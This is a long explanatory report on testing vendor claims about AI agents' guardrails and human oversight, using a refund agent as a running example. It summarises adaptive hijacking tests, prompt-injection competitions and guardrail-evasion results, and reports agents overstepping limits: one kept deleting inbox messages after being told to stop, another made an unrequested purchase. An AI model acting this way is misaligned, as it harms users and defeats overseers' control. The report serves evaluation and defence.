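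The sorting is difficult. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) uses a "bag-of-words" method, which counts words regardless of their order, to identify sustainability talk in US companies' quarterly earnings calls with investors. Such methods can mistake "a very good business climate" for a statement about climate change, an example given in *Greenwashing* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). More recent detectors use language models that take context into account, such as ClimateBERT, which Bingler and colleagues developed to identify companies' climate commitments. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) instead scores conference calls for word choice, tone and rhetorical structure that can mislead without any false statement.

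Accuracy figures for these detectors can mislead. In *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing* (2023), the best model had an accuracy of about 86 per cent on sustainability reports but an F1 score of only 0.67. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that deserve a flag, with recall, the share of items deserving a flag that the detector finds.

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are misleading. A detector flags 140 of these, along with 78 honest claims. Its accuracy is 86 per cent and its F1 is 0.67, yet more than a third of its flags are wrong. A detector that flagged nothing would still be 80 per cent accurate.

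Even a perfect vagueness detector wouldn't find false claims, because a vague claim may be true and a precise one may be invented. Vendors can also ask a chatbot to rewrite their marketing until the detector stops flagging it.

### Comparing words with outcomes

He and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing what companies said with what they did. They used 107,464 earnings calls by 4,060 US companies between 2007 and 2021.

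They first had to find "green talk", which they defined as positive statements about a company's own environmental record or plans. They labelled 4,000 random sentences about climate by hand, and only 691 were green talk. A model trained on these did little better than guessing, so they added 1,000 sentences that were more likely to qualify and dropped 1,500 that weren't green talk. They then trained FinBERT, a language model specialised in financial text, on 90 per cent of the resulting sample and tested it on the remaining 350 sentences.

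The model correctly classified 90 per cent of the test sentences as green talk or not. This figure does not measure how well it detects greenwashing. The test was also easier than real use because green talk made up 35 per cent of the test sentences but only 17 per cent of the original random sample. At the same error rates, about 30 per cent of the sentences the model flagged in the random sample would not be green talk.

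Next, He and colleagues ranked companies each year by share of green talk and by number of environmental incidents, such as pollution scandals. The incident data came from RepRisk, a data provider that searches more than 100,000 public sources and excludes what companies say about themselves. The greenwashing score is in effect the sum of the two percentile ranks, divided by 100, except that a company with no green talk scores zero.

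Adding the two percentiles can give the same score to companies that differ in important ways. A company at the 95th percentile for talk and the 25th for incidents scores 1.2, and so does one at the 40th for talk and the 80th for incidents. The first company may talk a lot because it has done a lot of good work.

Companies with higher scores later had more environmental incidents, more enforcement actions by the US environmental regulator and higher carbon emissions, but they didn't produce more green inventions. The link with later incidents is weak support for the score because incidents already make up half of it, and a company with many incidents this year will probably have many next year too, whatever its managers say. Enforcement actions and emissions are better checks because they come from other sources, although a company with many incidents would probably do badly on those too.

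High scorers also received better environmental ratings, which fits the suspicion that some rating agencies reward talk.

Malakar reached a more favourable conclusion from earnings calls, finding that companies whose managers discussed the environment more also did more to reduce pollution and later received more green patents. The two results don't directly conflict, because Malakar measured how much managers discussed environmental topics, whereas He and colleagues counted only positive statements and combined them with incidents. But the results suggest that a lot of talk alone is poor evidence of deception.

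Text might still be useful if it could predict official penalties. *DeepGreen* (2025), a system for detecting greenwashing in Chinese companies' financial reports, starts from the question of whether it can. No agent-safety equivalent of RepRisk's incident counts or the environmental regulator's enforcement records covers most products, so a similar score for agent vendors would have very little to check their claims against.

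### Comparing a company's words, pictures and spending

The closest existing tool for AI claims compares several kinds of material at once. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, assembled 88,412 quarterly records on 4,892 companies listed in mainland China, from 2019 to mid-2025. Their detector looks for AI washing, or exaggerated AI capability, in five steps:

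1. It extracts individual AI claims from the company's written reports.
2. For each claim, it finds the most relevant images and video from the company's own material.
3. It estimates whether each item supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. It checks AI patents, job advertisements, research spending and computing purchases for signs that the company has the technology.
5. It combines the results into a risk score from 0 to 100.

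One manufacturer wrote that it had fully deployed AI to detect defects on all 12 of its production lines, but its own video showed a person checking the parts by hand. It had applied for no AI patents in two years and had advertised no AI jobs. The detector gave it a score of 87.3. A software company that made similar claims scored 12.1, having published detailed technical diagrams, applied for 14 AI patents in a year and sharply increased its AI hiring.

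On records from 2024 and 2025, the full detector had an F1 of 0.882. A version that used only text reached 0.657, and one that compared text, images and video but ignored patents, hiring and spending reached 0.818.

Wen and Guo examined 400 errors and found that 41 per cent of the false alarms involved young companies with ambitious plans and little to show yet. Of the cases the detector missed, 38 per cent involved companies whose diagrams and videos matched their false claims.

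### When the labels contain the answer

Training or grading such a detector requires deciding which companies were AI washing. Wen and Guo first used a rule to select companies that talked about AI more than 75 per cent of companies in their industry did, but invested less in it than 75 per cent did. Experts then reviewed 6,000 of these candidates and 2,000 other records.

The detector also uses the strength of companies' AI claims and signs of how much they invest in AI, so it could score well partly by reproducing the rule that generated the labels. This may explain some of the improvement from 0.818 to 0.882 when Wen and Guo added patents, hiring and spending. The experts reviewed only 8,000 records, but the data contain 10,972 positive cases, so at least 2,972 of the positive labels must have come from another source.

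Wen and Guo also tested the detector on 1,247 records where China's securities regulator had confirmed a violation. This is a better test because the regulator made its decisions separately. The detector found 89 per cent of the violations. Wen and Guo also report a precision of 81 per cent, but if every record in the test was a violation, no flag could be wrong and precision would be 100 per cent. They don't explain which honest companies they added, or how many, so the 81 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often the detector would wrongly flag an honest company.

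The same mistake would be easy to make with agent vendors. Suppose a researcher labels as "safety washing" every vendor that makes many safety claims and publishes no tests, and 40 of 100 vendors fit. A detector that learns this rule will match every label, but that shows only that it can recognise vendors that fit the rule. Suppose an independent team then attacks all 100 vendors' agents and finds serious failures in 15 of the 40 and in 10 of the other 60. Measured against these failures, the detector has a precision of 38 per cent and a recall of 60 per cent.

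Attacking a random sample of the agents would give labels that don't depend on what vendors publish, much as the back-checks did in Gujarat. Researchers would learn more about a detector's accuracy from even 50 tested agents than from thousands of rule-generated labels.

Imperfect detectors can still help people decide what to read first, and Wen and Guo recommend using theirs this way. In their trial with 14 regulatory analysts, those who received the detector's reports identified more cases of AI washing and worked 43 per cent faster. The analysts found the assessments of individual claims the most useful part of the reports. The same applies to a furniture retailer considering the refund vendor, whose sales page promises a human "always in control" while its manual describes unattended overnight processing. The retailer would learn more from seeing that contradiction than from a risk score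 of 87.

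## Testing claims about guardrails

To find out whether the refund vendor's guardrails work, someone has to try to make the agent do what they are meant to prevent. Comparing the vendor's sales page with its manual can expose a contradiction, but it doesn't test the guardrails themselves. The right test depends on the kind of guardrail, because some make an action impossible and others only make it less likely.

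### Five kinds of guardrail

Vendors use the word for at least five different things.

| Guardrail | Example in the refund agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Screening customers' messages for hidden instructions, and the agent's replies for other people's addresses | Usually a second AI model, sometimes a fixed list of patterns |
| Instructions to the model | "Refuse refunds requested more than 30 days after delivery" | Only the model's own compliance |
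| Permission limits on tools | The payment software rejects a refund above $200 that no employee has approved | Ordinary software |
| Isolated environment | The agent runs where it can reach the order records and payment system but nothing else | Ordinary software |
| Spending and rate limits | The agent can pay out at most $2,000 a day | Ordinary software |

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "neural" guardrails, where a model judges whether something is safe, from "symbolic" ones, where program code checks a rule. Only a symbolic guardrail can rule out an action completely.

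A permission limit blocks only what its rule describes. A fraudster who can't get $5,000 in one refund might ask for 25 refunds of $200. The permission limit would allow all of them, but the daily spending limit would stop the agent after ten.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) recommends isolation, detailed access controls, filtering and logging for every agent a business deploys. Logging doesn't block anything, but without it nobody can count how often the other guardrails fail. The systems in that study didn't always record the agent's intermediate steps.

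### How many rules software can enforce

Hong and colleagues reviewed the 126 safety and security rules for three test agents: an airline's customer service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They judged that ordinary software could enforce 93 of the rules (74 per cent), all but five of them with only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

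The remaining rules concerned tone, not making things up, following steps in order, and common sense, such as judging whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. A language model wrote the medical rules, so the share could differ in a real business. The airline agent most resembles the refund agent, and software could enforce 42 of its 51 rules.

The researchers then gave the agents the rules only as instructions, and counted the runs in which an agent broke at least one rule that software could have enforced. The airline agent did so in 52 per cent of runs with the model GPT-4o and 20 per cent with the newer GPT-5. The highest rate was 78 per cent, for the medical assistant when simulated users tried to manipulate it.

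Once the researchers moved those rules into software, the violations became impossible by design. The agents also completed slightly more tasks, although several of the gains were not statistically significant. The improvement may be partly because the software returned a reason when it rejected an action, so the agent could try something else.

The count of zero violations left out every rule that software couldn't enforce, so these agents weren't necessarily safe. Someone also has to translate a written policy into code correctly. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that automates this step. In simulated retail conversations, the system cut violations from 188 to 40 over 456 runs without making the agent less active, but that still left about one violation for every 11 runs.

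The furniture retailer should therefore ask the refund vendor which rules are in the software. It can check the $200 limit in an afternoon by requesting a $201 refund. It needs a failure rate for the guardrails that depend on a model.

### What a vendor has to specify

The refund vendor's claim that its guardrails "block unsafe actions" is too vague to test. Hong and colleagues found a similar problem in research. Of the 80 benchmarks (standard sets of tests) for agent safety and security that they reviewed, 85 per cent included no requirement precise enough to verify.

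A vendor can make its claim checkable by giving seven details.

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The harm covered | A filter that catches abusive language may do nothing about fraud |
| The product version and configuration | The vendor may have tested a different model, or stricter settings than its customers use |
| Whether the guardrail is on by default | Customers may never switch it on |
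| The test set | Easy or familiar cases produce a high score |
| The rate of missed harms | A count of blocked attacks leaves out the ones that got through |
| The rate of wrongly blocked actions | An agent that refuses everybody never pays a fraudster |
| Who ran the test | A vendor can pick the cases on which its own product does best |

Public benchmarks don't show buyers how agents behave at their default settings. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on agent security, found no benchmark that tests this.

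The test also has to be repeatable. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) sets out a procedure in which testers hold the model, instructions, tools and data constant, run each task several times, add hostile versions of it, and repeat the tests whenever the product version changes. A platform must also meet certain minimum requirements and, unlike in an averaged ESG rating, a high score elsewhere can't make up for failing one.

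The refund vendor could rewrite its claim like this:

> In version 4.2, the payment software rejects any refund above $200 that an employee has not approved. An AI filter blocks smaller refunds that break the customer's refund policy. Both checks are on by default. In October 2026 the vendor paid an outside laboratory to send 5,000 invented requests, in English and Spanish, to the complete agent at its default settings. The agent paid 12 of the 3,000 requests it should have refused (0.4 per cent) and refused 60 of the 2,000 it should have paid (3 per cent). It paid no unapproved refund above $200. The laboratory wrote the requests in advance and did not adapt them to the agent's weaknesses. Customers can download the requests and results.

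This is less impressive than the original, but the retailer can use it. Suppose the retailer gets 10,000 refund requests a month, 200 of them invalid. At these rates the agent would wrongly pay about one of the 200 and wrongly refuse about 290 of the other 9,800. The retailer might well decide the refusals are the bigger problem.

How often a guardrail wrongly blocks harmless actions also affects whether staff can trust its alarms. *StepShield* (2026) compared detectors of misbehaving agents. One caught 86 per cent of the bad cases but also flagged 78 per cent of the harmless ones, which made it useless in practice. The best detector caught 95.4 per cent of the bad cases and flagged 5.6 per cent of the harmless ones. Since 8.1 per cent of the test cases were bad, about 60 per cent of its alarms were correct. If only 1 per cent of cases were bad, about 15 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

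### The arithmetic of a clean test

Some vendors may report that their agent had no failures. Surgeons made similar claims about keyhole operations in the 1990s, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them that an operation can still be risky even if it has caused no complications so far.

If an agent fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

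*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Eypasch and colleagues give this rule for samples larger than 30.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 300 |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 1 |

So an agent that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail 100 times in 10,000 actions. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 per cent for 300 trials.

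The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes ten requests and rewords each 30 times, the agent may treat all 30 versions of a request alike. In the worst case, the test then contains only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent.

Testers can miss failures too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the refund vendor's testers read the agent's messages but never checked the payments, they might notice only half of its mistakes. The upper bound on the failure rate after 300 trials with no observed failures would then be 2 per cent.

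Finally, the bound covers only conditions like those in the test. If every test request was in English and about a sofa, the result is weak evidence about requests in Spanish or about deliveries that arrived broken. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of hidden instructions on unfamiliar material. One detector missed far more attacks when the text involved computer code. Another wrongly flagged 92 per cent of harmless texts when the testers made them look like instructions, and the usual overall score showed neither problem.

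### Attackers who adapt

The bound also doesn't cover fraudsters, who search for requests that work. Even if only 1 per cent of attempts succeed, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are adapted to the model they target. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in an existing public test hijacked the agent 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on another, and the success rate rose to 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that the testers hadn't designed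 them for.

Anthropic has since replaced that model, so the percentages don't describe current agents. But a vendor that had run only the fixed test could truthfully have advertised that its agent resisted 89 per cent of attacks.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success on every task, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The agent must have resisted some tasks much better than others, so CAISI suggests looking at the result for each task. A hijacked agent also does much less damage by sending a harmless email than by sending out a customer database.

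Public competitions let many more people search for weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 simulated scenarios. To succeed, an attacker had to plant text that made the agent do something harmful, usually without revealing it in its final message to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

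CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that no model resisted every attack and that successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate during the competition. Even if each attempt had only a 0.5 per cent chance of success, 600 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The paper also reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

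Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action to aim for, so they had an easier job than most real attackers, but they had only one turn to influence the agent. Several laboratories whose models were tested also sponsored the competition and supplied co-authors, though participants didn't know which model they were attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that used a similar design with 22 models and 44 scenarios.

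Adaptive testing matters most for guardrails that depend on a model, because clever wording might get past the model but shouldn't affect a limit in the payment software. The retailer should ask whether the vendor's testers could change their approach after each failure, and how long they had to test.

### Tests of commercial filters

Many vendors buy their filters from another company. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrail models and products on material from eight fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity. They took more than 1,000 safety rules from published policies, generated texts that broke each rule, and paired those texts with harmless ones on the same subject. Some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, a start-up that sells guardrails.

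In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) sent 1,018 inputs from public security datasets to four commercial products. Two products, from Amazon and Microsoft, appear in both studies.

| Test | Harms caught by Amazon Bedrock's guardrail | Harms caught by Azure Content Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, finance | 53 per cent | 0 per cent |
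| Kang and colleagues, cybersecurity | 80 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Li and colleagues, mixed attacks and harmful requests | 87 per cent | 84 per cent |

Microsoft may not have designed its filter to recognise financial misconduct. The configuration may also have differed, since Li and colleagues counted an input as blocked if either of two Azure services flagged it. Either way, a vendor that says only that its agent "uses Azure Content Safety" has told the retailer very little about protection against fraudulent refunds.

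Kang and colleagues also took harmful texts that five of the best guardrails had all caught, altered them to evade detection, and tested the same guardrails again. The share of altered texts that got through ranged from 20 per cent for the most robust guardrail to 93 per cent for the least robust.

Li and colleagues work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, whose product came first of the four tested. It caught 96.5 per cent of the harmful inputs, compared with 95.3 per cent for Lakera Guard, which came second. The difference is ten inputs out of 852, and the company had decided which inputs counted as harmful. Each product wrongly blocked between 10 and 14 per cent of the 166 harmless inputs, but these were borderline cases, and ordinary requests would probably cause fewer errors.

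NeuralTrust, another guardrail vendor, reports that its product beats Amazon's by 18 percentage points and Microsoft's by 59 at detecting attempts to make a model ignore its rules. Either vendor could have come first in its own test without falsifying anything, by training its product on the sort of material it later chose for the test.

Testing by an outside laboratory removes some of that freedom. F5, which sells security software, reports that SecureIQLab sent its guardrail product 19,679 hostile inputs and that the product blocked 19,356, or 98.36 per cent. This claim is much better than "blocks unsafe actions" because it gives a count and names the tester. But the percentage covers only hostile inputs, so it doesn't measure how often the product blocks harmless ones. The 323 hostile inputs that got through could also matter a great deal if they led to payments.

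F5 concedes in *Setting the standard*, as Anthropic does, that such tests have no broadly accepted, rigorous standard. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that the testing firm NSS Labs has proposed a framework for testing systems as they run, with support from F5, Amazon's cloud division AWS, and Microsoft. All three companies sell guardrails that such tests would assess.

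### From the model to the finished agent

Many vendors use safety results from the model's developer. These are relevant, since a model that is easy to hijack is a poor basis for an agent, but the same model behaves differently with different tools. In Hong and colleagues' medical test, agents running on GPT-5 broke enforceable rules in 39 per cent of runs with general-purpose tools and in 23 per cent with eight tools built for the job.

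The rest of an assistant's software can matter more than its guardrails. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested assistants on tasks designed to induce them to contact people without the user's request. Three base models avoided violations in 45, 65 and 68 per cent of runs. An assistant called Fo did so in 93 per cent, and in 91 per cent with its guardrails off, so little of its advantage came from the guardrails. Fo also exchanged more messages with its simulated user during these tasks, which may have helped it avoid mistakes.

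Guardrails did more to protect private information. Fo kept it private in 91 per cent of runs with guardrails and 79 per cent without, while the base models ranged from 62 to 82 per cent. Guardrails made no difference in situations that none of them covered, and Fo was just as likely to accept a meeting on the user's behalf with or without them.

Software around a model can also add risks. ZwillGen (2026) warns that tests of the model alone miss important failures in agents that hold credentials and act across connected systems. For example, a refund agent's model might correctly refuse to reveal a customer's address in conversation, while the agent's email tool automatically attaches the whole order record, including the address.

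Vendors reply that they can't vouch for the finished agent because their customers configure it. This is largely true. Staufer and colleagues found that Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules. AI Radar, an unofficial digest of AWS announcements, describes a new Amazon service that only scores how risky an input looks. The developer decides what score is too high and whether to block the input, try again or just record it.

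Some deployers test their guardrails carefully. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer service agent whose developers added their own filters to Amazon's, for instance to block questions about internal processes. They measured the output filters on examples of good and bad replies, had people attack the agent through a realistic copy of its interface, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

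But if the refund vendor can't predict how its agent will behave once a customer is using it, it has no basis for an unqualified promise that the guardrails block unsafe actions. It can still test the default configuration, publish the result, and say which settings would weaken the guardrails. The retailer is then responsible for whatever it changes. For example, if it raises the approval threshold from $200 to $500, the vendor's test no longer shows that the payment software will stop an unapproved refund of $300, and the retailer should rerun the relevant requests.

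## Testing claims about human oversight

The refund vendor also claims that a human is always in control. The furniture retailer can quickly confirm part of this by checking that the payment software holds any refund above $200 until an employee approves it. Finding out whether that employee would notice a fraudulent $900 refund is harder, because the retailer has to test its own staff as well as the vendor's software.

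### Five kinds of oversight

When vendors write "human in the loop", they may mean any of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example in the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | An employee confirms each refund | Reviewers get tired and stop reading |
| Approval of risky actions only | An employee confirms refunds above $200 | Nobody sees the mistakes below $200 |
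| Live monitoring | An employee watches the agent work and can step in | The agent may act before the employee reacts |
| Review afterwards | An employee checks some of yesterday's refunds | The money has already gone |
| Stop control | A manager can switch the agent off | Somebody first has to notice a problem |

An employee who approves a refund sees it before the money leaves. Under the other three arrangements, the damage from a mistake depends on how fast somebody notices it and whether they can still undo it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of such failures, includes a case in which OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs when the user had only asked it to find cheap ones.

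Stop controls can fail too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. A switch that cuts off the agent's access to the inbox would have been safer.

### Levels of autonomy

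Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | How a refund agent might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee handles the case and asks the agent to look up the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent share the cases, and the employee can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the case but asks the employee's opinion, for instance on whether the damage looks genuine |
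| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the employee only when it is stuck or needs a signature |
| 5 | Observer | The agent handles everything, and the employee can only read the log or use an emergency off-switch |

The level is a design decision, so a very capable agent can still work at level 1. One agent can also work at several levels. The refund agent is at level 4 for refunds above $200 and at level 5 for smaller ones if nobody has to approve them. A vendor could truthfully say that people can see everything a level 5 agent does and switch it off at any time. The retailer should therefore ask for the level of each type of action.

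Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's autonomy level by first running it without help, then involving a person more and more until the agent succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, though a busy customer may give it less.

### Supervised in design, unattended in use

Business agents often run at a higher level of autonomy once they go live. According to Staufer and colleagues, customers typically build these agents on a visual canvas, where they choose the triggers, permitted actions and guardrails. Eight of the 13 enterprise platforms the researchers examined offer AI help with this work, at level 1 or 2. After launch, a new email or a database change can start the agent, which then often runs at levels 3 to 5. The researchers list six products whose agents can complete a task this way with no person involved, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, IBM watsonx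 and OpenAI's AgentKit.

When a customer creates an agent in HubSpot's Breeze, its actions require approval by default. But agents that start on an automatic trigger can run in the background without approval, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop them.

A sales demonstration can easily hide a change in human oversight between day and night. A vendor selling a refund agent to a retailer might show an employee approving each refund in the afternoon, although the agent issues refunds alone overnight. The retailer should ask an existing customer for the log of an ordinary night, with the approver's name and the approval time beside each refund, because the agent acted alone wherever those columns are blank.

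### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He argues that such policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm. He proposes requiring an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and then to submit that evidence to public review.

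Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. With agents, reviewers also often lack the information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

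Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55 per cent | 92 per cent | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43 per cent | 90 per cent | 23 seconds |
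| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33 per cent | 88 per cent | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24 per cent | 86 per cent | 33 seconds |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information. It is uncertain whether the last display was better than the full log, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference includes zero. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Their task was probably easier than that of real reviewers in one respect, because half the requests they saw were unsafe. An employee who sees one unsafe refund request in 50 has less reason to stay alert.

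Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of these excessive actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, but then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and so blocked only 40 per cent overall.

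Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. The action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan also recruited some people only for the standing-rules group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised. But participants felt similarly in control under every arrangement, including the one that blocked least, so a customer survey in which users report feeling in control is poor evidence that they are.

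A reviewer's confidence is not reliable evidence that they have caught an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed defects that passed the automatic checks, and were often highly confident when they missed them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

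### What approval rates show

Agent developers can see how people respond to approval requests in daily use. Users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the figure at 93 per cent. Many users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

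A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 2 per cent of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 2 per cent of requests at random also approves 98 per cent, but catches only 2 per cent of the dangerous ones.

Evaluators have to plant errors to tell careful reviewers from careless ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, in each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

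Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. In a separate test on 52 real actions where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

People who stop approving actions may still be supervising. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, another study by Anthropic researchers, found that experienced users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent as it works. Nobody watches the overnight refund queue, so the retailer couldn't rely on live monitoring there.

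### The arithmetic of review

Few businesses check everything an agent does. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said their oversight relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

How much spot-checking achieves depends on two numbers. Let *r* be the share of actions that people review, and *c* the share of errors they catch among the actions they review. If errors are spread evenly, the share of errors that remains is

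1 − *r* × *c*

Suppose the refund agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 200 of them are wrong. Employees review 10 per cent of the actions and catch 60 per cent of the errors they see. The reviewed actions contain about 20 errors, so the employees catch about 12. The vendor could truthfully say that people review 1,000 of the agent's actions every month, even though about 188 errors remain.

The employees would catch more errors if they reviewed the 1,000 riskiest actions, such as large refunds and refunds to new customers. If these contained 140 of the 200 errors, the employees would catch 84 and leave 116. In the formula, the share of errors that are in the reviewed actions (here 70 per cent) replaces *r*.

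| What people review | Errors they see | Share they catch | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1,000 actions | 20 | 60 per cent | 188 |
| The riskiest 1,000 actions | 140 | 60 per cent | 116 |
| All 10,000 actions, carefully | 200 | 60 per cent | 80 |
| All 10,000 actions, when tired | 200 | 5 per cent | 190 |

The last row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers after 50 requests. At that rate, employees who reviewed everything would catch fewer errors than if they carefully checked a random tenth. To match the review of risky actions, they would have to catch 42 per cent of errors across all 10,000 actions. Reviewing them all would also take about 92 hours a month at 33 seconds each, compared with nine hours for 1,000.

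Directed review depends on how well the retailer guesses which actions are risky. A fraudster who learns that employees check refunds above $200 will ask for $190. The retailer also needs to check a random sample of the other 9,000 actions. Those actions contain 60 errors in this example, so a sample of 100 would probably include one or none, and a sample of 900 would include about six.

The formula also assumes that an error does no harm once somebody catches it. If employees review refunds the next day and recover the money only half the time, they undo only six of the 12 errors they catch in the random tenth, and the other 194 errors still cost the retailer money.

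### When approval becomes a burden

Vendors reply that constant approval makes agents useless. An agent that asks about every step saves little work, and people who answer hundreds of requests stop reading them. The evidence from Anthropic's testers supports this. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, makes the same argument for Cursor, a coding tool in which an AI model now reviews actions that need a judgement in context. The model blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats. But Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the model misses, and missing more of them would also reduce interruptions.

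A vendor can reasonably replace most approvals with an automatic check, but it then has to change its claim about human oversight. "An AI model checks risky actions" describes a guardrail, and the buyer should ask for its failure rates. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Sending people fewer requests doesn't necessarily make them more careful with the rest. In Yan's experiment, participants with standing rules got about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved a larger share of the excessive actions they were asked about. The kind of decision may matter more than the number of requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Some may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, but they do seem to read the plans.

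*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that people see the plan before consequential work begins and confirm irreversible or ambiguous steps, and that agents prefer reversible actions, such as drafts. The retailer could apply this by having the payment software hold the night's refunds until noon. The agent would still clear the queue with no staff on shift, and an employee could cancel suspicious refunds in the morning. Customers would wait a few hours longer for their money.

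### Evidence for an oversight claim

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the quality of oversight as something an organisation can measure. Six pieces of evidence would help considerably to test the claim about human oversight of the refund agent.

| Evidence | What it would tell the retailer |
|---|---|
| Share of actions reviewed | Whether "always in control" means every refund or one in fifty |
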